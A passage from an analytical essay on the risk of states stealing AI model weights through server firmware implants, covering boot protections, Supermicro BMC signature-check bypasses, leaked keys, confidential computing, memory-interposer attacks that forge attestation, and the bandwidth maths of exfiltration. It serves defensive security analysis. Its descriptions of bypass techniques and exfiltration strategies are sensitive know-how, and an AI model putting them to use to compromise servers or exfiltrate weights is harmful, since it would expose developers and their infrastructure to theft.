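NIST classifies verified boot as detection rather than protection. *Signed Recovery*, which describes the recovery feature in EDK II, follows this scheme and puts Intel's Boot Guard under detection and signed updates under protection. The difference matters to a buyer because a manufacturer can truthfully advertise signed firmware even if the server checks the signature only when somebody installs an update. Such a server would not check firmware that an attacker wrote to the flash chip some other way, for example with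 a programming device clipped to it.

All four protections depend on a root of trust, which Regenscheid describes as something the rest of the system has to rely on because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". The draft therefore requires that a successful attack on the firmware not also defeat the part that detects it, and that software running under the operating system be unable to interfere with that part.

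### One implant on six servers

If an attacker with physical access puts an implant in the flash chip that holds a server's UEFI firmware, what happens at the next boot depends on which protections the server has.

| Protection | At the next boot | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates only | The implant runs | Nothing |
| Secure Boot only | The implant runs, because Secure Boot checks only what starts later | Nothing |
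| Verified boot | The server stops, if the check covers the altered part | That the server is down |
| Measured boot | The implant runs, and the TPM holds an unfamiliar value | Nothing, unless somebody compares the value |
| Measured boot with attestation | The implant runs, but another machine sees the mismatch and can withhold keys or work | Which server has unexpected firmware |
| Verified boot with recovery | The server restores a good copy and starts normally | Perhaps a log entry |

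Verified boot stops an implant only if it checks the code that contains the implant. Boot Guard checks the first block of the UEFI firmware, and that block has to check the rest. If the manufacturer left out the second check, an implant in the rest of the firmware would still run.

In attestation, a checking machine called the verifier sends the server a random number, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old report. The server's TPM signs that number together with its register values, and the server adds a log of everything it measured. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log and compares them with the signed ones. If an implant deleted its own line from the log, the two sets would no longer match. The verifier also compares the log and registers with reference values, as TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) explains.

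The implant is already running during these checks, but if the operator sends weights only to servers that have passed, the machine has nothing worth stealing yet. The operator also has to maintain the reference values, because every firmware update changes some of them. A team that sees hundreds of false alarms after each update may stop investigating them.

Recovery keeps the cluster running, but it does not close the route the attacker used. Regenscheid warns that restoring a vulnerable version may start a cycle of attack and recovery. Overwriting the altered firmware can also destroy evidence of the attack, so the draft advises manufacturers to keep a copy where practical. Without that copy, an operator might never know that a state had compromised the server.

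### Where the named designs fit

A product's name does not always indicate which of the four protections it provides. *Boot Guard*, a page in the documentation for the open-source boot program Slim Bootloader, describes two modes. Verified mode stops an unauthorised first block of firmware from running, while measured mode only records the firmware and does not halt on an error. Knowing that a server has Boot Guard is therefore not enough to tell whether an implant would run.

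| Design | Where it sits | What it does about altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Boot Guard | Intel processors and chipsets | Blocks an altered first block, records it, or both |
| AMD Platform Secure Boot | A security processor inside AMD's server processors | Blocks an altered first block |
| Intel Platform Firmware Resilience | A separate chip on the server board | Checks the flash contents and restores a good copy |
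| Google Titan | A separate chip on Google's own servers | Checks the boot firmware before the server starts, and gives the machine an identity for attestation |
| OpenTitan | A published design for a root-of-trust chip | Supports verified boot and attestation; the rest depends on the product |
| Caliptra | A published design for a block inside a larger chip, such as a processor, GPU or drive controller | Mainly records and attests to that chip's firmware |

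Many customers want a separate chip because protection built into the processor covers only part of the machine, according to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*. A server also has a BMC, network cards and drives, and Regenscheid notes that it may need several independent roots of trust.

NVIDIA's DGX B300 has root-of-trust chips for its BMC and UEFI firmware, and its GPUs check their own firmware. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists a silicon root of trust, automatic recovery, rollback protection, and remote attestation for its recent Intel and AMD families, with the caveat that certain features may not apply to all products. One of those families includes a board for AMD's MI300X accelerators. Dell and HPE also advertise roots of trust in their servers' management hardware. HPE's comes with its iLO controllers, but the eight-GPU HPE Cray XD670, on which Eclypsium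 confirmed the MegaRAC flaw, runs AMI's BMC software. Buyers therefore have to ask about the exact model. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra together, but that doesn't show which of their current chips contain it.

### Supermicro's signature check

A Supermicro BMC checks a signature before it installs new firmware. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro fixed five flaws that let an attacker get around that check.

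*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the BMC verifies an uploaded firmware file. The BMC takes the manufacturer's public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the uploaded file. A table in the uploaded file lists the parts that the signature covers, and the BMC hashes those parts and checks the signature against the result. Because the uploaded file supplies the table, an attacker could include the genuine parts for the BMC to check and put different code where the BMC would run it.

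NVIDIA's offensive security team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The fix restricted where the listed parts could be located and which could count as signed. Ivanov's team at Binarly found a way to obey the new rules and still replace the program that starts the BMC. Supermicro disclosed this second flaw as CVE-2025-7937 in September 2025.

Supermicro disclosed CVE-2025-6198 at the same time, a similar flaw in a newer motherboard, the X13SEM-F, which is documented as having a root of trust for the BMC. Binarly altered the Linux kernel in the BMC's firmware, and a real board accepted the file and ran the altered kernel. The root of trust missed the change because it checked only the boot loader at start-up. This flaw is the most relevant in the series to the third premise, because the altered code ran at every start even though the protection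 was present.

Both fixes also failed. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that the update for CVE-2025-7937 added new checks but removed the ones that had fixed the original flaw. Binarly reported the newer board's remaining problem on 16 October 2025, according to its *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Supermicro published the problem as CVE-2025-12007 on 17 January 2026 and, the same month, released fixes for it and for CVE-2025-12006, its counterpart on the older board.

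Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 code and concluded that it closes the flaws, with two reservations. First, Supermicro still signs with the same private keys. Second, on the X13SEM-F, the older checks ran in a protected environment separate from the BMC's operating system, but the new ones run in that operating system, where an attacker with root on the BMC could potentially bypass them.

All of these attacks require the attacker to have administrator access to the BMC or to trick an administrator into installing the file. This requirement is a real barrier on an isolated management network, but a lower one where root on the host is enough to create a BMC account through KCS. An attacker who gained root there could then use the flaws to install an implant that survives reinstallation of Linux.

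There is no good evidence that anyone has exploited CVE-2025-7937 or CVE-2025-12006, which let attackers bypass validation of Supermicro BMC firmware updates. CISA's assessments recorded no exploitation of the first in September 2025 (GCVE, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2025) or of the second in January 2026 (MITRE, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*). GCVE's database also includes an entry from a commercial threat feed that lists CVE-2025-7937 as exploited, with 70% confidence and no details. The feed added the entry on 25 September, a day after Ivanov published his analysis, so it may reflect the publicity rather than an attack.

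Binarly tested general-purpose motherboards, not GPU servers. Ivanov says a wide range of Supermicro products use the older board's method of checking, but finding out whether a particular GPU server was affected requires looking in Supermicro's notices.

### Signing keys that got out

Even a perfect signature check accepts anything signed with the right key. In 2023, a criminal group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and published the files it stole. Binarly found that the files included private Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products and firmware signing keys for 57.

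The Boot Guard keys are the more serious loss. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its key into the chipset, and neither the manufacturer nor the owner can change it later. Someone with the matching private key could sign an implant that those machines would accept for as long as they are in use. MSI mostly makes personal computers, so the leak barely affects GPU servers, but a server maker whose Boot Guard key leaked would have the same problem.

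PKfail, which became public in July 2024, concerns a different key, the Platform Key at the top of the Secure Boot hierarchy. Whoever has its private half can change which signatures the machine accepts. AMI supplied an example key with its firmware code, and some manufacturers shipped products that still used it. The private half of that example key had leaked. Supermicro confirmed that some of its products were affected and issued fixes. The leaked key would help an attacker install a bootkit on the disk, but it does not defeat a root of trust that checks the UEFI firmware with another key.

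Supermicro has had a similar problem in its BMCs. Ivanov reports that the root of trust on some boards used test keys to check parts of the firmware during start-up, and that the X13SEM-F was still affected in September 2025. Supermicro replied that additional logic verifies the firmware image with its production keys. That answer is not very reassuring, given the flaws in the update check.

States have used stolen keys before. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The stolen keys were for Windows drivers, but a company also has to store its firmware key somewhere and use it for every release.

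Regenscheid says that devices need a way to recover from a compromised key, for example by updating the keys they accept. He also points out that a key store that allows updates is more exposed to tampering than a permanent one. A manufacturer therefore has to weigh the risk of tampering against the risk of being unable to replace a stolen key.

### Old firmware with valid signatures

An attacker without the signing key can sometimes install old, flawed firmware that the manufacturer has already signed. iLOBleed prompted a dispute about such downgrades, and in 2025 Ivanov found that the X13SEM-F would accept an older version of its BMC firmware.

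NIST's draft requires an update mechanism to be able to prevent unauthorised returns to a vulnerable version. The common method is a counter in the chip that only goes up, which lets the chip reject any firmware with a lower number. Supermicro's January 2026 fixes block downgrades on the two boards because the older files keep their parts in places that the new check does not allow, which is a weaker safeguard than a counter. Ivanov recommends also changing the signing keys, so that the boards would reject the older signatures.

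Operators have a reason to dislike strict rollback protection. If an update makes 5,000 servers unstable, they will want the previous version back the same day. Regenscheid suggests that a device could allow a rollback only when somebody is physically present. That would work for one laptop, but in a data centre staff would have to go to each server, so an operator might prefer to leave rollback enabled.

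Secure Boot has the problem on a much larger scale, because firmware still trusts old boot programs such as the versions of shim that ESET reported and the Windows boot managers that BlackLotus, and later BlackX, exploited. In *Signed and Dangerous*, Matrosov and Pagani measured how many boot programs a typical machine accepts by comparing 4,000 recent firmware images from most of the large manufacturers with Binarly's database of more than 10 million UEFI modules. On average, an image trusted about 1,500 of those modules, and some trusted more than 4,000.

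A flaw in any one of these modules can be enough to bypass Secure Boot. If, for illustration, each module independently had a one in a thousand chance of containing a usable flaw, a machine that trusted 1,500 of them would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%, chance of accepting at least one flawed module. The researchers found a flaw in a module signed by Microsoft. Microsoft then revoked 14 modules, as well as 30 trusted copies of the UEFI Shell that could let an attacker run unsigned code.

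Matrosov and Pagani propose that operators replace the standard certificates with their own, so that servers start only programs the operator has signed. This remedy suits AI developers better than most owners. An office with many kinds of computers would struggle to maintain it, but a cluster whose servers all start the same Linux image needs to accept very few programs. The operator must then protect its own signing key.

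### Code that arrives after the check

Verified boot and measured boot check firmware as it starts. If an attacker later gets code into memory through a flaw, such as the network-boot vulnerability CVE-2026-97631, the flash chip still contains the genuine firmware and the record in the TPM still looks right.

Another flaw, which Supermicro listed in August 2024, affected the first four generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. It let an attacker with root access change the configuration of System Management Mode even after the firmware had locked it, and potentially run code hidden from Linux. In March 2025, Supermicro reported a flaw in AMI's UEFI firmware on some AMD boards that let a local attacker change something after the firmware checked it but before the firmware used it, which could also lead to code execution.

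A third case involves microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD's processors are designed to accept only microcode patches with a valid signature, but Google found a weakness in the signature check that let an administrator load arbitrary patches. Such a patch disappears when the machine loses power, and it doesn't change the firmware in flash.

A restart removes all of this code, so none of it is a firmware implant. The code still weakens the defence, because an attestation report made at start-up becomes less informative every day the server runs.

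NIST's draft guidelines only partly cover this. They require protection in memory for "critical" firmware, meaning the parts that handle updates, detection, recovery and important settings. According to the draft, most of the start-up firmware on a PC-style machine is typically not critical. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* describes Keylime, an open-source tool that keeps checking a server after it starts. But Keylime relies on Linux to measure the programs it runs, so it could miss code in System Management Mode. Restarting servers more often and attesting them each time would at least force an attacker to break in again, though it would reduce the time available for computing.

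### Whether better designs would remove the faults

The faulty checks were largely mistakes in particular products that better engineering can fix. Supermicro could have had the BMC itself determine which parts the signature must cover, and it could have extended the start-up check to the kernel. Neither change needs new research. A counter can prevent most rollback. Smaller and better-tested firmware would have fewer flaws that let code in after the check, though it would probably still have some.

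Open designs let outsiders find mistakes before a manufacturer makes the chip, which is valuable for the parts that nobody can change afterwards. NIST notes that an immutable hardware root of trust may be impossible to patch, and advises keeping it as small as possible. Google's researchers found that AMD's microcode check relied on an example key from a public standard, a mistake that outsiders might have caught in an open design. Anybody can read the source of OpenTitan and Caliptra, and OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* bases an open specification for root-of-trust firmware on NIST's three principles.

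Still, open code only helps if competent people read it. EDK II is open, yet the network-boot flaw went unnoticed in it for years. The Supermicro case suggests that independent testing of fixes matters at least as much. NVIDIA's team found the first flaw, and Binarly found the rest by testing whether the fixes worked and whether other boards had the same weakness. A developer that buys thousands of servers could make such tests a condition of purchase.

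Better designs also take time to reach servers. From January 2025 to January 2026, an owner who installed every Supermicro update as it came out still had BMC firmware that Binarly could replace. A top-tier attacker with years to prepare could find such flaws privately and use them before the vendor fixes them. Servers bought before a design improves may stay in use for years.

The third premise is therefore true of many servers as owners run them today. It is weaker for a server that verifies all its firmware at every start, blocks rollback, and must pass attestation before it receives any weights. No state is publicly known to have gotten an implant past that combination. An attacker would probably need the manufacturer's key, access to the hardware before delivery, or an unpublished flaw in the root of trust.

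### Stolen keys and altered chips

An open design does not protect against a stolen signing key. The thief can sign an implant with a higher version number than the current firmware, and it will pass both the signature check and the rollback counter. Attestation can still reveal the implant because it uses a hash that identifies the exact firmware version, and the implant's hash will not match any release the operator knows.

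Checking firmware against reference values works only if an attacker who steals the firmware signing key cannot also change those values. Manufacturers often sign the values themselves, as Solidigm does for its drives, so an attacker deep inside a manufacturer might obtain both keys. An operator is safer with its own list of values, made from firmware it has examined, or with a public log in which the manufacturer must enter every release. A secret version made for one victim would be missing from that log.

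A public log can't expose an implant that is in the official release. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network management software, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed to about 18,000 customers. If a state did this to a server maker, every server would report the same expected hash. The best defense is for an outside party to compile the published source code and confirm that the result is identical to the released file, but few server makers publish enough of their code for that.

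Altered hardware is even harder to defend against, because a malicious root-of-trust chip could approve the implant and sign a false report about it. As a precaution, Supermicro lists X-ray checks of its motherboards, which might reveal an added component but probably wouldn't show a changed circuit inside a chip. NIST also mentions products that stop a server from starting until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer.

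In a separate guide, NIST shows how buyers can confirm that the parts inside a delivered computer match a record the manufacturer stored in it. This check should catch anyone who swaps a part on the way to the data centre, as the NSA's IRONCHEF required. It would not catch a chip that an attacker had altered before the manufacturer recorded it. Such an attacker has to get the chip into the right servers, which is difficult when a factory supplies thousands of customers but easier when a single AI developer orders a whole production run.

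## From a firmware foothold to a copy of the weights

An attacker who gets an implant past a server's roots of trust still has to obtain usable weights and get them out. The fourth premise is that a firmware foothold makes both possible. These are separate problems, since an attacker might read every byte in a server's memory and still have only a slow, guarded connection for sending it out.

### What each foothold can read

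*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that without confidential computing, anyone with enough privileges can read the weights in host memory and on the links to the GPUs.

An implant in the host's firmware can gain those privileges. It could read host memory from System Management Mode or change the Linux kernel as it starts. It wouldn't need to alter the GPU's firmware, because the GPU exposes its memory to the host through a range of addresses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100, states that the host's administrators can freely read and change GPU memory unless the GPU is in its confidential mode.

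Other footholds give the attacker less.

| Foothold | Weights within reach | Keys and storage passwords | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host firmware | The server's share of the model, in host and GPU memory | Yes | A way to recognise and reassemble the data |
| BMC | Usually none directly | Those on unencrypted drives, after a restart | Code on the host, which the BMC can help to plant |
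| Network card or DPU | Whatever passes through it unencrypted | Perhaps, by DMA | Loose IOMMU limits, for the DMA route |
| GPU | That GPU's share of the model | Perhaps, by DMA | A way past NVIDIA's signature check |
| Drive | Files that no software encrypted first | Perhaps, by DMA | Loose IOMMU limits, for the DMA route |

An attacker who compromises one server may gain more from its storage credentials than from the weights in its memory. If a model is split across eight servers, each holds about an eighth of it in memory. But each server also needs a credential to load its part from shared storage, and on many systems that credential would let it read the whole file. An attacker who copied the credential could then fetch the complete model. Developers can reduce this risk by giving each server access only to its own part, and only while it is loading.

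A stolen copy is also easier to use if it comes from the file in storage rather than from GPU memory. The software that runs a model splits it among GPUs and rearranges the numbers to suit the hardware, and a thief who copied GPU memory would have to undo this. The file is in an orderly format, and the program that reads it is probably on the same server.

### How processors protect a virtual machine

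Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret even if the host's firmware is hostile. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Both protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical one. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them.

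With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that it never gives to the hypervisor or the host's operating system. The data is unencrypted only inside the processor, so an implant that reads the memory gets encrypted data.

Before the virtual machine receives any secrets, the processor signs a report of its own firmware versions and of the software that started in the virtual machine. A developer can keep the key to the weights on another computer, which releases it only after checking the report. Gu and colleagues list the boot firmware, System Management Mode, the host's operating system and its peripheral devices among the things an attacker may control without defeating the protection. The designers therefore planned for a host that might contain the kind of implant that ran on Windows computers.

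The developer must still trust the processor, its security firmware and microcode, and all the software inside the virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, describes two further limits. Once data leaves the virtual machine for a disk or network, only ordinary software encryption protects it. The design also assumes that the company housing the running server will not attack the hardware, even though it treats the hypervisor that company operates as untrusted.

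### How NVIDIA extends the protection to GPUs

An encrypted virtual machine would do little to protect a model on a GPU if the host could still access the GPU's memory. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode, starting with the Hopper generation. The mode requires TDX or AMD's equivalent.

When the GPU starts in this mode, its firmware and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine set up shared secret keys. The driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared area of host memory. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them, and stores them in a protected region of its own memory. A firewall inside the GPU blocks the host from accessing that region.

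Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading about 4.2 million control-register addresses on an H100 from the host. Turning on confidential mode cut the share that returned data from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why any remain readable.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU also blocks every path from the BMC to a customer's data and lets the BMC read only basic health information. Hopper GPUs send data to one another unencrypted even in their eight-GPU protected mode, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links too.

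| | Processor (TDX or SEV-SNP) | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Encrypts the virtual machine's memory | Encrypts traffic with the processor; a firewall guards GPU memory |
| Who holds the keys | The processor | The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine |
| What attestation covers | Processor firmware and the virtual machine's starting software | The GPU's identity, firmware and settings |
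| Firmware the developer must trust | The processor's security firmware and microcode | The GPU's firmware, plus everything the processor's protection depends on |
| Firmware that may be hostile | UEFI, BMC, network cards and drives | The same |

An implant in the GPU's own firmware would be inside the protected area, so the defence against it is NVIDIA's signature check and attestation. The GPU signs its attestation report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA built into the chip. The report contains 64 measurements, which a program in the virtual machine compares with NVIDIA's reference values.

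Gu and colleagues found that a hostile host could see some of the control information that accompanies commands to the GPU, and might be able to repeat or reorder commands. The leaks they list do not include weights. But they tested one GPU at a time and could not assess the path used by NVIDIA's CUDA software, whose source code is closed.

Thiergart and colleagues criticise a more basic weakness, Blackwell's dependence on the processor. An attacker who defeats TDX or SEV-SNP can also reach the weights on the GPU. Thiergart's team points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trust in the processor, as a possible remedy. They also warn that a hostile host might leak data by combining individually permitted operations, which current products don't prevent.

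Manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks, but according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA excludes only "sophisticated" ones and includes "basic" ones. One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to prevent a device inserted into the memory connections from leaking data or code. Two months after NVIDIA published that goal, researchers showed that such a device could do so.

### Attacks on the memory connections

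*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The team built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, a few weeks after two related ones.

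TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them without breaking the encryption. The attacker needs both physical access and control of the host's operating system.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key behind attestation from a fully updated Intel server, which let them forge reports from any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without protection, by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

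*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, exploits the same weakness, but with an interposer that makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory. Manufacturers would have to change the processor's encryption circuits to remove the weakness. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers resisted such attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write, but it could protect far less memory.

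| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on older DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory | Physical attacks are outside the design's scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host's operating system | Intel's attestation key; signing keys on AMD | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
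| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host and a way to rewrite its flash chip | Forged attestation on one AMD generation | AMD sees no need for action |

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to release mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the encryption. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that such attacks only confirm the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. That position is reasonable for a company whose cloud provider guards its buildings well, but it is less reassuring against a top-tier attacker, who might recruit one of the provider's technicians.

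Guards also can't prevent the forged reports, because an attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key in private, and use that key to make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. If the developer's systems sent the decryption key for the weights to any machine with a valid report, the attacker's machine could receive it. The attacker would first have to reach those systems, perhaps through an implant inside the cluster.

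Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from specific processors they know to be in a safe place. An AI developer can do this more easily than most users of confidential computing, because it can record the identity of every processor when it installs the servers. The list would exclude the attacker's own machine, but not a server in the data centre that the attacker had physically tampered with.

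### An attack that begins with rewritten firmware

A newer attack needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse, which affects AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin used the BMC to rewrite the server's flash chip, ran their own code on the processor's security chip, and extracted the secret that attestation relies on. They could then make the server report any firmware version, including one in which AMD had fixed the flaws they used.

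The fault that let the researchers run their code is in a part of the chip that AMD cannot change after manufacture. They reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, an earlier step in the same attack, which exploits a flaw disclosed in 2021. But that flaw is still usable, and BadFuse defeats AMD's defence against it, which was to make attestation reveal outdated firmware.

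Shen and Qin say an attacker could use the same flaw to bypass Platform Secure Boot, AMD's hardware root of trust, which checks the first block of UEFI firmware. The attacker could then install an implant, and the server would still start normally. AMD advises concerned owners to rewrite the flash chip with official firmware. Shen and Qin also report that the vast majority of motherboard manufacturers leave Platform Secure Boot unconfigured, so on many servers an attacker would not need the flaw to get past it.

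BadFuse does not threaten the DGX B300, which has Intel processors rather than AMD's Milan chips from 2021. But it shows that the rest of a server's firmware can sometimes undermine confidential computing, since access to a BMC was enough to begin an attack that ended in forged attestation. Shen and Qin list other recent attacks in which a hostile host defeated SEV-SNP through faults in AMD's firmware or microcode. AMD has released updates for these faults.

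Fewer people have tried to steal weights this way. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Extracting a short key and decrypting everything with it would usually be easier than recovering a trillion parameters by observation.

Confidential computing still makes theft much harder, because an implant in host firmware is no longer enough to read the weights. The attacker also needs a flaw in the processor or GPU, a stolen manufacturer key, a way into the software inside the virtual machine, or physical access.

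### Whether developers use it for their own weights

Speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed a well-configured server with eight B200 GPUs by about 1–3% when running models and 10–13% when training them. With poor configurations, the slowdown was 30–40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though they compared the same machine with the protection on and off.

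They did not measure traffic between servers, which they say is harder to handle in this mode. A training run that fills a large cluster depends on that traffic, so the overhead of protecting a whole frontier training run may be higher than they measured.

Support for several GPUs is also recent. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the confidential mode on Blackwell for one B200 at a time and an eight-GPU protected mode for Hopper (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could test all eight B200s together. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for an entire rack of its newer Vera Rubin GPUs.

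Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who want to hide data from the cloud provider, but that doesn't show that frontier developers run their own models inside it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance among things the field should do, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. They would probably not have ranked confidential computing so high if they thought developers had already fully adopted it. Outsiders should therefore not assume that a developer protects its own weights this way unless it has said so.

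### How long a copy takes to leave

Once an attacker can read the weights, the main obstacle is their size. The time needed to send them is

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ transfer rate.

A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 8 × 10¹² bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending them at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives transfer times for other precisions and rates.

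| Bits per parameter | Size | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5.1 years |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 1.3 years |

Inside the cluster, an attacker could quickly gather the parts of a model on one server. One of the 800-gigabit network cards in a DGX B300 could in principle carry the 1-terabyte copy in ten seconds. The slow step would be sending the copy outside.

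Storing weights at 4, 8 or 16 bits is realistic, and Asad and Grunseid tested models at all three precisions. A thief who found a 16-bit copy could round the numbers to 4 bits and send a quarter as much data. The copy would be slightly worse, but a state that wanted the model's abilities might accept that. Lossless compression usually saves less, because trained weights look nearly random. If it shrank the 8-bit copy by 20%, the transfer at 10 megabits per second would take 7.4 days instead of 9.3.

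An attacker can steal the weights faster by sending them over several connections at once. If a site has ten connections, each limited to 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls them all can send 100 megabits per second and finish the 1-terabyte copy in 22 hours. Controlling 1,000 servers, each limited to 100 kilobits per second, gives the same total. The operator therefore has to cap the cluster's total outbound rate, because limits that look strict for one machine can add up to a high total.

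### Why a limit can work despite compromised firmware

An operator can limit how much data leaves by routing all outgoing traffic through a separate device that passes only a fixed number of bits per second. An implant in a server can control what the server sends, but it cannot make that device pass data faster. The implant could encrypt the weights or hide them in what look like ordinary answers, which might fool a filter that inspects content but wouldn't help against a device that only counts bits.

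The device that enforces the limit must be outside the attacker's control. If the server's own DPU enforced it, an attacker who ran code on that card might remove it. A separate limiter also has firmware, which a top-tier attacker could try to compromise. But an operator needs only a few limiters, and they can be much simpler than a server and need not share the servers' passwords or management network. An operator could also use a link whose hardware physically cannot exceed the limit.

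Thiergart and colleagues propose limits enforced in hardware for this reason, and argue that they prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. Anthropic has introduced a preliminary version. According to a copy of its announcement posted on AI for Less Suffering, the company expects that rate limits will eventually be low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. In its report on these measures, Anthropic says they protect the weights against non-state attackers, which is not evidence that the present limits would stop a state.

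The two approaches give very different limits. Suppose the smallest useful copy is 0.5 terabytes. If the operator is confident of detecting a theft within a week, it can allow transfers at up to about 6.6 megabits per second. If it assumes it will never detect the theft and wants the transfer to take at least a year, the limit falls to about 127 kilobits per second.

A limit that low may be impractical for a popular service. If each user receives 200 bytes of text per second, 100,000 simultaneous users need 160 megabits per second. At that rate, an attacker could send out the 1-terabyte copy in 14 hours, but using all of that capacity would cut off every user and be noticed. Using 5% of it would be less conspicuous, and the transfer would take about 12 days.

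Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest shrinking the outputs first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. The limit therefore suits a model that is used mainly for a developer's internal research better than one that serves the public.

The operator also has to find every route by which the weights could leave. A limit on the production network alone would leave the management network open. A technician could also carry the weights out on a drive without using any network. A single cache drive from a DGX B300 could hold three of the 1-terabyte copies. Destroying old drives on site closes that route, provided that staff cannot take one out first.

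A bandwidth limit does not protect encrypted copies of the weights stored outside the limited area. If an attacker already had an encrypted backup, an implant would only have to find the key and send it out. A typical key is 256 bits long and would cross even a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in under three milliseconds. The developer can prevent this by keeping such keys in hardware that the host cannot read, or by never letting encrypted copies leave the limited area.

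The first half of the fourth premise is therefore true of host firmware on a server without confidential computing, while the second half depends more on the building and the network than on the server. If a cluster has a fast connection to the outside and no strict cap on outbound data, an attacker with a firmware foothold could get a complete copy of the weights within hours, but a cap that covers every route out might keep the attacker from getting anything useful for years.

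### Stealing one model or every model

A state that wants to steal a single model once may not need persistence. Ordinary malware running as root could send the 1-terabyte copy over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in 2.2 hours, and wiping the server afterward would not undo the theft. A firmware implant would help the state only to get in, or to stay hidden while waiting for the right model.

Persistence becomes more useful as the connection gets slower. During a nine-day transfer, the operator might reinstall the server, and only a firmware implant would survive. Over 2.5 years, firmware updates could also remove the implant, and the attacker might have to break in again. The attacker would keep the parts already received, so each interruption would only delay the theft. But if the developer replaced its best model every six months, a copy that took 2.5 years would be five generations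 behind by the time it was complete.

An attacker who wants each new model does need persistence, or the ability to break in repeatedly. A firmware implant could provide persistence for as long as the developer ran new models on the same servers. But developers also build new clusters for new models, and an implant in the old servers would not carry over. The attacker would have to spread from one cluster to the next, steal credentials that worked in both, or get implants into the new servers before delivery.

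An attacker with lasting access can also steal files much smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a developer's research and software as well, because a rival could use them to build a comparable model. Limiting outbound traffic to 100 kilobits per second would delay the theft of a trillion parameters for years, but 100 megabytes of code and notes on how the model was made could still leave in 2.2 hours.

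## Whether a state would choose firmware over an easier route

The fifth premise is that a state would prefer firmware to the other ways of reaching the weights. A state that can build a firmware implant may still have no reason to use one. RAND's 2024 report contains the most detailed public estimates of how hard the other ways are.

### RAND's estimates for competing routes

For each of its 38 routes, RAND asked experts how likely a single operation was to succeed against a single target, and condensed their answers into a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's scores for the main alternatives to a firmware implant. OC3 covers criminal groups and insiders, OC4 standard state operations, and OC5 the top-tier attacker.

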